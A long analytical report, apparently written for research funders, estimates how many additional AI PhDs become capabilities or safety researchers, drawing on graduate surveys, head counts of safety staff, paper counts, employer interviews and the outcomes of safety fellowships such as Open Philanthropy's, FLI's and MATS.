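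A national government that pays for 100 additional AI PhDs should therefore expect perhaps 20 to 30 of the graduates to leave the country eventually. The loss is smaller if the aim is to help the country's companies. Shvadron and colleagues found that American patent owners made about 70% of the patent citations to papers that emigrating graduates published before leaving, and still made about 50% of the citations to papers they published afterwards. The new home country's share rose from about 2% to 10%.

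Emigration hardly matters to a foundation that cares about AI risk everywhere. Safety researchers who move from Boston to London still do safety research, and capabilities researchers who make the same move still speed up AI, though perhaps less if they have less computing power there.

Immigration is a bigger problem for estimating the world total. Stanford HAI finds that 55% of those who earned American PhDs in AI software fields in 2024 were not US residents. Suppose a student from Beijing turns down a place in Toronto to take a newly funded one in Texas. The US gains a PhD, but the world total rises only if Toronto gives the empty place to someone who would not otherwise have trained. The estimate that each federally funded trainee adds roughly one PhD counts American doctorates, so it may overstate how much funding adds to the number of AI researchers worldwide.

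### What "industry" includes

The 62% of AI graduates who go to industry are not all capabilities researchers, and some don't develop AI at all. Hedge funds were until recently among the best-paying employers for these graduates, and Fortune (2025) reports that they can pay a new PhD more than $1 million a year.

Quartz used older CSET data on graduates of the 20 leading American AI programmes since 2014 who had joined publicly traded companies. Their employers included carmakers, large retailers and magazine publishers. Alphabet, Google's parent company, hired the most, 290 of the 1,126, but only 24 of those went to DeepMind. The DeepMind figure understates how many did capabilities research, since other parts of Google also worked on improving AI. The data also leave out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly traded.

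More recent data on the labs exist, but they don't include degrees. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis by Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 research and advanced engineering staff at ten AI companies. Since 2022, this kind of hiring has grown by 23% a year across the sector. The number of such staff has grown by about 97% a year at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic, compared with 27% at DeepMind, which started from a much larger base.

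By a rough calculation, new AI PhDs can account for only a small part of this growth. If the 23% refers to the number of staff, the ten companies added about 3,900 people in the past year. The departments in the 2024 Taulbee Survey reported 308 new AI PhDs going to industry. Even if all 308 had joined these ten companies, they would have made up less than a tenth of the increase. The rest must have come from other countries, other subjects, other employers and people without doctorates.

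No lab seems to publish the share of its researchers who have a PhD. In an informal count from Anthropic's early days, 12 of 24 technical staff had one, nine of them in physics and none in machine learning. Anthropic has grown fast since then, so the count is too small and too old to describe its current staff, but it does show that a frontier lab could start without machine learning PhDs. DeepMind has usually wanted a doctorate for research scientists but not for research engineers. The Council of Economic Advisers notes that OpenAI has hired researchers straight from high school.

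So a shortage of AI PhDs would not necessarily stop these companies from growing, because they can hire other people. That weakens the worry that more places would speed up AI, at least a little, but does not remove it, since a doctorate may matter most for the few people who choose a lab's research directions.

A job at a frontier lab isn't always a research job either. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that sales and related roles grew from 17% to 31% of open positions at Anthropic over about a year, and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Much of the growth was in technical jobs helping customers use AI. These figures are for vacancies, not existing staff, but some AI PhDs probably take these jobs.

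The Taulbee data do not separate safety researchers from other AI graduates in industry research. A graduate who joins Anthropic to study whether models deceive their users would appear in the same category as one who joins to make the next model cheaper to train. The survey has separate specialities for robotics, security and computing education, but none for AI safety. In the federal survey, NCSES finds that research and development is the main activity for 65.5% of computing graduates with definite jobs, but the survey has no category for the purpose of that research.

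Official records therefore don't give even a rough figure for the share of AI PhDs who go into safety. Estimates have to come from direct counts of safety researchers. The share who go into capabilities work is a little easier to estimate, because it is large enough for job records to put some limits on it.

### A range for the capabilities share

The 2024 Taulbee Survey is the best starting point, since it separates research jobs from other jobs and AI from other specialities. The number of graduates in each row below comes from Siek and Batten. The percentages are guesses at the share of people in each kind of job who do capabilities research.

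| First job | AI graduates | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry, research | 229 | 40% | 85% |
| University research (postdocs, researchers, tenure-track staff) | 134 | 25% | 60% |
| Industry, other or unspecified | 79 | 0% | 50% |
| Everything else | 55 | 0% | 0% |
| All known jobs | 497 | 25% | 63% |

The low guess assumes that more than half of industry researchers work on safety or apply AI to other work, such as trading shares or designing drugs. The high guess assumes that most companies employ AI researchers to make their AI better or cheaper. University researchers get lower percentages because more of them study theory or apply existing methods to other sciences, though many new general methods come from universities. Teaching staff and government employees are in the last row, and a few of them surely do some capabilities research.

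Adding the 48 graduates whose jobs departments did not know widens the range slightly, to between 23% and 67%. So roughly a quarter to two-thirds of AI PhDs start out in capabilities research, and the example's invented figure of 45% falls near the middle. At these rates, 60 additional PhDs would add about 15 to 40 capabilities researchers, compared with 27 in the example. The range is wide mostly because we don't know what industry researchers do, so better records of who went to industry would hardly narrow it.

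The range describes all AI graduates, but a funder needs to know about the additional ones, who may be different. If new places go mainly to departments with spare supervisors, and frontier labs recruit less from those departments, a smaller share of the extra graduates will end up at those labs. But a new place may also attract someone who would otherwise have become a software engineer, and that person may be more likely to want to work in industry. We can't tell from the records, because they don't show which graduates would have done a PhD without the new money.

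First jobs are also a poor guide to whole careers. A postdoc can join a company two years later, and people at the labs often change employers. According to Nolan, a quarter of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic. Someone who starts in capabilities research can also move to a safety team at the same company, and no graduate survey would record the change.

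Part of the gap looks fixable. Shvadron and colleagues have already sorted decades of American dissertations by technology and tracked the graduates through their later papers. A government could fund the same work for safety topics, which would show how many students write safety theses and how many still publish on safety ten years later. It would miss people who turned to safety only after their PhD and lose track of anyone whose lab doesn't let them publish.

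## Head counts, surveys and interviews on who does safety research

Safety researchers are hard to count. Counting the technical staff of safety organisations gives about 600 people, while counting people who have written safety papers gives nearly 10,000.

### Counting people

According to 80,000 Hours, a few dozen people worked full time on reducing the risks of advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand did in 2025. An informal count from 2025 gives a similar total of 1,100 full-time equivalents (two people working half time count as one), with about 600 in technical research and 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy. An AI PhD leads mainly to technical jobs, so 600 is the more relevant number here.

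The number is rough. The person who made the count listed 70 technical organisations and guessed how many people worked at each from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. Large companies are especially hard to count because many of their staff work on safety only some of the time. One reader noticed that the new version had also raised the figures for earlier years, apparently because earlier counts had missed people. If that pattern continues, the reader thought, the true number could be 50–100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 technical researchers.

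There is another reason to suspect that the 2025 count is too low. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has reached more than 7,000 people, and 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time safety roles. That is almost as many people as the whole 2025 count, although many safety researchers surely never took a BlueDot course. Either the count missed some safety jobs, or BlueDot defines them more loosely.

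The growth rate is uncertain too. A curve fitted to the 2025 data gives 21% a year for technical researchers, but it assumes that every organisation has always had as many staff as it has now. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having a full safety team in 2010, so the early field looks too large and the growth too slow. The same author had estimated 300 technical researchers in 2022. The 2025 count is double that, which means growth of about 26% a year, though part of the increase came from a longer list of organisations. At these rates, the field would add roughly 125 to 155 technical researchers in a year. Yet 80,000 Hours cite an estimate that programmes will train around 2,000 safety research fellows in 2026. Unless the field is growing much faster than these rates, most of these fellows will not go straight into full-time safety research.

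Counting authors gives much larger numbers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from 12 AI conferences for safety and ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard irrelevant matches. They found 9,634 people who had written on safety but not on ethics between 2020 and 2025. Only 1,233 had written more than one such paper. The rest may have done one safety project and moved on, or may be students who have just started. Another 2,328 people with at least two papers had published on both subjects.

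So perhaps a thousand people do technical safety research as their main job, and several thousand more do some of it. Many graduates of general PhD places who contribute to safety will probably be in the second group, most of whom are left out when only safety organisations are counted.

### Counting papers

Safety papers are easier to count than safety researchers. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading AI and AI ethics conferences based on their titles and abstracts. The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total. Most of the growth in share came after 2023, when it was 1.5%. A similar count of three large machine learning conferences found that safety papers made up 6.1% of the total in 2025 and 8.3% in 2026, although one of the three had not yet taken place that year.

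Silva counts work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems as safety research, and puts papers on the reliability of narrower models in a separate class and papers on discrimination or privacy under ethics. Silva chose this definition because AI companies use a similar one in their safety policies, but criticises it for leaving out harm to Black communities. Applying a different definition to the same papers gives a very different share of safety research.

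| What counts as safety | Papers, 2020–2025 | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|
| Only control, deception, dangerous capabilities and biological risk | 28 | 0.04% |
| Silva's definition | 2,182 | 3.1% |
| Silva's definition plus AI ethics | 6,408 | 9.2% |

Conferences publish almost nothing on the dangers in the top row, which are the ones that people who fear an AI catastrophe talk about most. Nearly three-quarters of Silva's safety papers are about interpretability, training models to behave as intended, or red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its flaws. A funder who cares only about catastrophic risk might reject many of these papers. But counting conference papers understates the work on catastrophic risk, because much of it appears in reports, blog posts and workshop papers.

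Safety's share of AI research depends as much on what safety papers are compared with as on how safety is defined. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), part of CSET, defines safety very broadly, yet its *Still a drop in the bucket* puts safety at only about 2% of AI research from 2018 to 2023. Newer ETO data show 11,829 safety articles with American authors between 2019 and 2024, or 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* counts nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, roughly 10% of all AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles in total. On these figures, safety's share is just under 3%.

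This is lower than Silva's 6.4% partly because ETO covers earlier years and includes every AI article in English, even those by researchers who use AI to read X-rays and have little reason to study safety. The better guide depends on where the new places are. Students in a leading machine learning department are likely to resemble the people who publish at Silva's conferences. Most of UKRI's AI centres tie their students to a field such as health care or farming, so ETO's figure may suit them better.

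Safety papers no longer come mainly from safety organisations. Of 954 safety papers from 2026 whose text was available, only 150 had a clear link to a known safety organisation or funder. Many of the other authors presumably work in ordinary computer science departments. This is encouraging for general PhD places, because it suggests that students can end up in safety research without holding a place reserved for it.

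### A range for the safety share

These figures allow a rough estimate of the share of general places that lead to safety research. The low case starts with ETO's figure of 3% of papers, and the high case with the 8.3% from the 2026 conferences. Not every graduate stays in research. In the 2024 Taulbee data, departments knew the jobs of 497 AI graduates, of whom 363 (73%) went into research at a company or university.

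Paper counts are also an imperfect guide to how many people do safety research, so the low and high cases adjust the result by a guessed factor of two. The low case halves it because many people who write safety papers spend most of their time on something else. The high case doubles it because some safety researchers rarely publish at conferences and because safety's share of papers may keep rising.

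| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Safety's share of papers | 3% | 8.3% |
| Multiplied by the 73% who go into research | 2.2% | 6.1% |
| Halved or doubled | 1.1% | 12.1% |

The growth in head counts allows a rough check. If a quarter to a half of the 125 to 155 technical researchers who join the field each year have just finished an AI PhD, and half of these trained in North America, that is 16 to 39 people a year. North American departments produce about 700 AI PhDs a year, if the estimate of those missing from the Taulbee data is right, so about 2% to 6% of them would go into safety research.

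The two methods share few assumptions, so their agreement is some evidence that the safety share is closer to 2–6% than to either end of the 1–12% range. The 10% used in the invented example now looks optimistic. With 60 additional PhDs, a safety share of 2–6% means one to four new safety researchers instead of six. If the other invented figures were right, the scheme would add between 7 and 23 capabilities researchers for each safety researcher, instead of 4.5.

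Like the range for the capabilities share, this one describes the average AI PhD, and additional PhDs may differ from the average.

### What AI PhDs say they want

CSET surveyed 254 recent AI PhD graduates of leading American universities about their careers. When they finished their PhDs, 80% planned to work in American academia and 60% in American companies, so many must have named both. For future jobs, 75% would consider academia, 68% a large company and 31% the government. Opportunities for growth, professional culture, technical challenges and control over their own research were each extremely important to between 64% and 70% of them. The graduates thought government jobs were worse on all four.

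Plans like these are a poor guide to what people do. In the 2024 Taulbee data, only 32% of AI graduates went into academia. The two groups graduated at different times and answered different questions, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many people who want an academic job take another one. People interested in safety could easily end up doing other work too.

CSET also found that American citizens more often considered a job's positive social impact, while international graduates, who earn most American computing doctorates, more often considered salary and immigration. If these preferences still hold, safety non-profits may struggle to attract many international graduates, because technology companies can usually pay more. Safety teams at frontier labs would have less difficulty attracting them.

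Surveys about safety tend to reach people who already have an opinion on it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts on catastrophic risk. The researcher emailed 1,090 people, including about 100 machine learning PhD students, and 10% replied. The researcher also invited people from a safety fellowship. There were too few replies to estimate how common an interest in safety is among AI PhD students in general.

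Applications are better evidence than survey answers because they take more effort. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, told Transformer that academia has no shortage of students who want to work on safety. Still, many MATS applicants are not AI PhDs, and some people apply to several programmes.

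Interest can also change during a PhD. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, asked several hundred people in the field what had led them there. Over 60% named a project, such as a course or a student group, as one of the most important reasons, according to 80,000 Hours. The survey left out people who took the same courses but chose other careers, so it cannot show how often such projects lead people into safety work. But if they do, funding safety courses and student groups in departments with many general places may be a cheap way to raise the share of students who choose safety research.

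### What employers say they lack

MATS has interviewed employers twice about whom they want to hire. In early 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues spoke to 31 senior researchers, managers, funders and others, and sorted safety workers into three types. Connectors think up new research directions. Iterators run experiments quickly and learn from the results. Amplifiers manage people and projects well, and know enough about the research to help those doing it.

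Most employers wanted iterators. Safety teams at frontier labs had long lists of experiments to run, and small organisations needed people to carry out the founder's ideas. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff wanted amplifiers even more than iterators, because they needed people to manage the team. Hardly any employers wanted an inexperienced connector, and one said there were already plenty of "big ideas" people whose ideas weren't very good.

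General AI PhDs look like a reasonable source of iterators. According to yams and colleagues, nearly all iterators proved themselves in another field before moving into safety, often as engineers in companies or universities. A recruit from outside safety may still need six months or more of extra training. General PhD places therefore help safety employers partly by adding to the pool they can hire from later, which a count of first jobs would not show.

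By late 2025, employers were more worried about supervision. After 23 further interviews, MATS Research reported that many talented junior researchers were entering the field but organisations had too few senior people to supervise them. Employers responded by hiring only people who needed little supervision. They trusted recommendations from safety researchers they knew much more than those from professors, who, in one interviewee's view, call every student brilliant. A PhD from a department with no links to the field may therefore help an applicant less than several months of work with a well-known safety researcher.

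Employers also expected AI to take over more of the routine experimental work. They thought that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people to carry out other people's ideas and more people with research taste, the ability to tell which questions are worth pursuing. Most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years. These changes would suit PhD graduates, who have spent years choosing and testing ideas, if the PhD taught them to do it well.

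MATS Research describes its findings as impressions from interviews rather than measurements, and it did not formally check how the 2024 predictions turned out. It also runs the kind of programme recommended in the interviews, so it has an interest in the findings. But *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) supports its report of a lack of skilled people, listing a shortage of researchers with the right technical skills among the field's main problems, along with too little money and uncertainty about what to study.

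### Whether safety needs more people with PhDs

In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Gleave, Ortega and McGowan argue that a PhD is usually the best way to become a research lead, someone who sets a research direction and supervises others, because students get feedback from a supervisor. A student who tests an idea alone may need six months to find out that it doesn't work. A good supervisor can often see the problem in a meeting, so the student can learn from one idea a week instead of two a year. The student also learns how the supervisor makes these judgements, and after a few years may have good reasons to disagree with them.

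Gleave and colleagues think the alternatives to a PhD usually offer less freedom or less mentoring. Independent researchers have freedom but often no mentor, and most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week. Engineers at a company learn to run experiments faster than PhD students do, but they mostly test other people's ideas. A PhD provides three to five years of funding and a supervisor whose reputation depends partly on how well the student does.

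The case holds only if the supervisor is good and the student wants to lead research, since a PhD isn't the best preparation for most safety jobs. A PhD is also unattractive to anyone who expects AI to transform the world within about five years, which is how long Gleave and colleagues say it takes to become a research lead. Gleave has a PhD from Berkeley and founded the safety non-profit FAR.AI, so he knows both academic and non-profit work, but he may be biased towards the route he took.

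Gleave and colleagues say that a typical PhD does very little to teach students to judge whether a result would matter for safety, because academics rarely get rewarded for that. This is the most important limit of general places, which can train someone to do good research without making them any more likely to choose a useful safety question. Students need to learn that elsewhere, for example at safety workshops or during an internship.

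One objection is that safety needs managers and founders more than it needs researchers. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, said on the podcast Into AI Safety that the easiest way to strengthen the field was to train amplifiers (people who manage researchers and projects). One respondent to a 2026 survey of safety leaders thought it much more important to recruit experienced people who could start and lead organisations than more junior people. The respondent saw most existing fellowships as internship programmes for the AI companies, and was fine with that, but wanted the field to do more. 80,000 Hours point out that the programmes expected to train 2,000 research fellows in 2026 will train only about 300 people for other kinds of safety work. More PhD places would do little to correct this imbalance, because few students learn to run an organisation during a PhD.

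Others think that people can learn safety research without a PhD. There is little evidence on which safety researchers have one. In an informal check of staff pages, about one in eight research staff at Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, had started a PhD, compared with half of Anthropic's early technical staff. Most research leads do have a PhD, so it seems to matter more for leading safety research than for taking part in it.

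Short programmes don't fully replace a PhD either. Yams and colleagues say that safety research skills usually take years to develop, while the research phase of MATS lasted only 10 weeks. MATS therefore looks for applicants who are already "90 percent of the way there". Many must have learnt to do research elsewhere first, at a university or in an engineering job. The careers of MATS alumni show what the programme can do with such people, but not what would happen if there were fewer of them.

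If supervision limits the field, doctoral places also have an advantage, because general PhD students take up the time of professors, who may know nothing about safety, rather than the time of senior safety researchers. Universities can teach people to plan and run research, so a safety organisation then only has to teach them about safety, but this works only if the graduates want to join one.

### Safety staff at frontier labs

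Many AI PhDs who go into safety will work for the companies that build the most capable systems. Whether to count them as safety researchers is the most disputed part of the estimate.

The number of safety researchers is disputed. For Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a business intelligence firm called Glass.ai searched LinkedIn, company websites and news articles for people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It found 373 among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4%. Glass.ai included temporary fellows and people who report bugs for a reward, and it must also have missed some staff whose work isn't public.

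OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told Mint that the estimates were too low but gave no figures of their own. Anthropic said that its safety work is spread across all its main teams and that a count of 119 people therefore greatly understates the effort. This objection has some merit, because an engineer who trains a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests while keeping it useful may be doing both safety and product work. But a company could make the same argument about almost any team, and outsiders can't check it without knowing what its staff work on.

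Some newer companies don't separate safety research from capabilities research. Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, describes Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded in 2024. Its only planned product is an AI system that is both safe and far more capable than people. The company describes its work as safety research, but its investors hope the work will advance capabilities, so someone doing a head count could reasonably classify a PhD graduate who joins it as either kind of researcher.

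Critics of the labs object more basically that safety teams may help the companies build dangerous systems. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports a concern that labs use their safety staff to look responsible while developing ever more powerful models. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, which campaigns against developing more powerful AI, argues that all the frontier labs are in the same dangerous race, including those many safety researchers see as the good ones.

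According to NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models*, more than 1,100 researchers at leading labs have signed a petition asking the US government to help slow AI development. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, left Google DeepMind over its defence contracts. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that competition between companies made it harder to put safety first. In October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

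People who think safety researchers should stay at the AI labs can point to what only insiders can do. They have persuaded their employers to give substantial computing power to alignment research. MATS Research found that outsiders can't properly study how to build safety methods into a commercial model, because each change must also leave the model's other abilities intact. If everyone who worries about AI left, the companies might fill their jobs with people who worry less. Critics answer that insiders can't do much if their managers won't accept limits on the product.

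A funder who agrees with Bengio would have to lower the safety share. In 2024, companies employed 229 of the 363 new AI PhDs who went into research. If the same proportion of safety researchers worked at companies, and all those companies were frontier labs, excluding them would reduce the likely range from 2–6% to about 1–2%. The real reduction would be smaller, since some companies that employ safety researchers don't build frontier models. The funder might also count the excluded lab staff as capabilities researchers, but adding a few percentage points would make little difference to a share that is already somewhere between a quarter and two-thirds.

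## Results of doctoral schemes and fellowships aimed at safety

If only about 2–6% of AI PhDs go into safety research, a funder who wants safety researchers could instead pick students who already want to do it. Several funders have tried this since 2018. Most publish the winners' names and the cost, but hardly any report what the winners did next. For the largest American scheme, the only way to find out is to match names on the old award lists with later public pages.

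### The Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship

Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, chose five classes of PhD students for its AI fellowship between 2018 and 2022. According to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018), it looked for students with academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning, and an interest in making the long-term effects of AI a central focus of their research. Bergal (2021) told applicants in *Open Phil AI Fellowship* that fellows received a stipend of $40,000 a year plus tuition and fees for up to five years.

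| Class | Applicants | Fellows | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | over 180 | 7 | $1.245 million |
| 2019 | over 175 | 8 | $2.325 million |
| 2020 | over 380 | 10 | $2.3 million |
| 2021 | 397 | 5 | $1.0 million |
| 2022 | not published | 11 | $1.84 million |

(For 2021, Open Philanthropy announced four fellows and then described five, so the table counts five.)

Open Philanthropy spent about $8.7 million on 41 fellows. The Future of Life Institute paid half the cost of five fellows in the 2022 class, so the full cost was about $226,000 per fellow. Five years of stipend would come to $200,000 before tuition, so many fellows probably drew the money for less than five years. Adam Gleave, for example, was already in the fifth year of his PhD when Open Philanthropy chose him in 2022.

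The scheme was only loosely targeted at safety. A staff member wrote in a forum discussion that the fellows were mostly not early-career safety researchers, and Open Philanthropy let them decide which research would be most valuable. One of the seven fellows in the 2018 class described work on making AI safe or aligning it with human values (he wanted robots to learn without doing damage), compared with seven of the eleven in 2022. Some of that increase may reflect a change in vocabulary, since "alignment" was a much more common term by 2022. A few fellows were plainly doing capabilities research. Aidan Gomez, in the 2019 class, was looking for ways to scale neural networks towards trillions of parameters, and Cody Coleman, in the 2020 class, was trying to make state-of-the-art models cheaper to produce.

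Open Philanthropy does not publish where the fellows went. In the class of 2020, at least three of the ten went into safety. Two of them, Ethan Perez and Alex Tamkin, appear in Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* among the potential mentors for Anthropic's safety fellows. The third, Dan Hendrycks, went on to run the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and co-wrote *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. Some of the other seven may also do safety work without appearing on a list like Anthropic's. In 2020 Open Philanthropy described Tamkin's research as unsupervised learning and did not mention safety, which suggests that a student's stated topic is a weak guide to their later work.

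Other fellows went on to make AI more capable instead. Gomez co-founded Cohere, which builds large language models, and Noam Brown, from the 2018 class, later joined OpenAI and worked on its reasoning models. It would be unfair to blame the fellowship for this, since Gomez had already co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and Brown had already built Libratus, the first AI to beat top human players at no-limit poker. Open Philanthropy also can't take much credit for Gleave's later work at FAR.AI, since he had done most of his PhD before the award.

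### The Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship

The Future of Life Institute's fellowship is much stricter about subject and about taking jobs at frontier labs. The institute lists 17 fellows: eight in the class of 2022, two in each of the next three years, and three in 2026. It shared five of the 2022 fellows with Open Philanthropy, so the two schemes together supported 53 people rather than 58.

The institute gives a current job for only one of the 17. Zhijing Jin is an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, where her lab's research includes how to make language models harder to misuse. Counting Jin as one researcher may understate her value to the field, because a new professor can supervise students for decades and the field is short of supervisors. Three other members of the first class, Stephen Casper, Cynthia Chen and Usman Anwar, worked together on a critical survey of RLHF, the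 method of training models on human preferences. The survey is some evidence that the fellows did safety research while the institute was paying them, but we can infer little from it about the rest of their careers. Most of the later fellows are presumably still students.

Even the Future of Life Institute's class lists need to be read with care. An earlier version listed one fellow, Yawen Duan, as starting at Cambridge in 2023, while the current one lists him as starting at Oxford in 2026. The institute's pause now covers all its fellowships, including those for postdocs and for AI governance. Its *Fellowships* praises what the fellows have achieved but doesn't say what the institute is reconsidering.

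### Doctoral centres in Britain

Britain has trained more people in this way than either American foundation, though with a broader idea of safety. SAINTS, at York, is one of UKRI's 12 AI doctoral centres. The University of York's *Sociology to play lead role in multidisciplinary centre for doctoral training* describes a plan to recruit 12 students a year for five years across computer science, philosophy, sociology, law and economics, for a total of 60 if every place is filled.

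Applicants to the University of York's doctoral programme in safe AI don't need a supervisor or a research proposal. According to the university's *PhD in Safe AI (SAINTS CDT)*, academics first read anonymised forms in which applicants match their interests to one of the centre's themes, then invite the best applicants to a group discussion and an interview. For 2026–27, the university offered a stipend of £31,000 a year to students eligible for home fees and £21,000 to everyone else, and covered fees for both groups. Over four years, the higher stipend comes to £124,000, excluding fees.

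There are no outcomes yet, because the first students have not finished. Whether their later work counts as safety research will depend a lot on how safety is defined. NATS, the company that runs much of Britain's air traffic control, supports SAINTS because it wants to be able to show that AI components in its own systems are safe. The centre's director of operations, Ana MacIntosh, says in the University of York's *SAINTS CDT partnership with NATS* that she isn't worried about AI systems running away by themselves. A graduate who checks AI tools for air traffic controllers would be a clear success for York, though perhaps not for the Future of Life Institute. Students in law or sociology will mostly not do technical research.

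The UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI (2020), an older centre at King's College London and Imperial College London, should have outcomes by now. It took 11 students in its second year, 14 in 2022 and 20 in 2023. It also describes the projects of 11 students from its first cohort. Six were working on subjects close to safety research as defined here: two on giving AI systems human values, two on explaining what a system does, one on proving properties of neural networks, and one on letting a system explore without doing harm. The other five had broader subjects, such as the behaviour of swarms or combining neural networks with logic.

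The centre doesn't report where members of that cohort went next. *Q&A with Richard Willis on his upcoming Postdoctoral role* (2025) announced that one of the centre's students was starting a postdoc on a project funded by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. This is a single success that the centre chose to publicise, so it is almost no evidence of what the average graduate does.

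Better figures aren't hard to collect. The University of Edinburgh's *Alumni Destinations* reports where graduates went from a centre in biomedical AI that recruited from 2019 to 2023. By autumn 2025, 42% were in industry, 42% in academia, 11% in research organisations and 5% in health care. These percentages are rough, since they could describe as few as 19 people, but collecting them took somebody perhaps a day.

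### New schemes in 2025 and 2026

The Cooperative AI Foundation supports research on how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people. It received 177 applications for its first class of PhD fellows, according to *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*. A year later, it offered the very best applicants up to $40,000 a year for living costs, for up to three years. For 2027, it will no longer pay stipends or tuition, and will instead give each fellow $7,000 a year for computing and conferences, $600 for wellbeing, and some money for equipment.

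The 2027 fellowship will produce almost no additional PhDs, in the sense used in the 100-place example, because $7,000 is too little to live on. It can still affect what existing students work on. A student whose supervisor will pay for experiments on only one subject might use the money to run experiments on another. At that price, the fellowship may be good value even if it changes what only a few students work on.

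Companies have started funding doctoral students too. Mace AI (2026) is paying for one at the University of Virginia for the 2026–27 academic year, with an option to renew. The student will work in a lab that studies how AI systems make decisions and how to evaluate them. Because the lab's subject is already fixed, the funding gives the student little extra freedom to choose a topic.

All these schemes are much smaller than general ones. *Google backs 148 PhD fellows with $13 million for AI research* (Rojas, 2026) describes a single year's class of fellows in AI and computer science across 38 countries. That class is more than three times the size of all five Open Philanthropy classes combined.

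### Should funders offer safety scholarships?

A forum post argued that funders should offer up to three safety scholarships a year. Funders were already paying for independent researchers and other people early in their careers, many of whom had no supervisor. According to the post, PhD students needed less of the funder's attention, produced work that other academics would respect, and were more likely to stay in the field, so if the independent researchers were worth funding, the students probably were too.

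The main benefit, on this argument, is bargaining power. A student who arrives with five years of funding needs only the professor's time, so the student can approach better supervisors at better universities and insist on a safety topic. An interested student is also one of the best ways to get a professor interested in a new subject, according to the post. As a small example, one alumnus of MATS, the mentoring programme for new safety researchers, reported getting more people at their university interested in alignment, and that their adviser was about to offer a course on safety.

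A commenter doubted that the money would give students much freedom, especially in the US. The commenter thought that good candidates rarely fail to get funding, and that even students with scholarships usually have to work on something their supervisor finds exciting, because otherwise the supervisor won't give them much help. The post's author replied that the scholarships would go to students who chose supervisors already interested in safety. That answers the worry about neglect, but professors who already work on safety are more likely to have safety grants that could pay these students without the scholarships.

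A scholarship might add PhDs or move students from other subjects into safety. It will add few PhDs if good candidates get funded anyway, and it will move few students if supervisors decide the topic regardless. The scholarship is a waste of money only if both objections are largely right.

The commenter's claim about good candidates looks weaker now that American universities have cut their intakes and turned away applicants they considered highly qualified. Whether it holds also depends on how a scheme chooses people. Bergal told students who already had funding that they were welcome to apply to Open Philanthropy, which makes sense for building a community but is a poor way to add PhDs. The Future of Life Institute takes enrolled students only if they need the money. The claim about supervisors is harder to test. A fellowship could change the topics of the many students who rely on assistantships,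 but nobody seems to have compared the thesis topics of similar students with and without one.

The post's author also expected critics to say that students without funding would be weaker than average, and proposed funding only students admitted to a top-ten university. The Open Philanthropy staff member was still not convinced that a much larger pool of safety students would be nearly as strong as the few already funded. Open Philanthropy had more than 380 applicants for ten places in 2020, so it could be far more selective than a scheme ten times larger.

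### The short route

MATS publishes much more about its alumni than any of the doctoral schemes does. In early to mid-2024, it surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Of the 72 who replied, 49% (about 35 people) were working or interning on alignment or control (methods for keeping an AI system safe even if it is misaligned). Another 29% (about 21) did alignment research independently, and 1.4% (one person) were working or interning on capabilities.

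In a 2026 comment, a MATS staff member gave a much lower ratio of eight alumni employed in safety for each one in capabilities. This ratio differs from 35 to 1 for several reasons, none of which implies a mistake in either figure.

The survey ratio depends on how one person is counted. MATS first reported that 7% of respondents worked on capabilities, then removed two people who had not finished the programme in time and two who had answered late. If the two late replies are included, three of 74 people worked on capabilities, and the ratio falls to about 12 to 1.

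The response rate was also only 46%, and alumni who had joined teams that train larger models may have been less willing to answer a safety programme's survey. The 72 replies imply about 157 alumni, of whom 85 didn't reply. If a quarter of those 85 had safety jobs, half the rate among the people who replied, the total in safety would be about 56. Seven people in capabilities would then be enough to bring the ratio of safety to capabilities down to 8 to 1. Three are already known, so only four of the 85 would need to work in capabilities.

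The newer ratio also comes from career records that MATS follows over time, so it can include later cohorts and people who changed jobs after 2024. It covers only employment, so it leaves out the independent researchers. The survey's categories overlapped, since some alumni on safety teams at frontier labs ticked both safety and capabilities.

The 8 to 1 ratio is therefore probably the better guide, and it is still very favourable. By the earlier estimates, general PhD places would add 7 to 23 capabilities researchers for each safety researcher.

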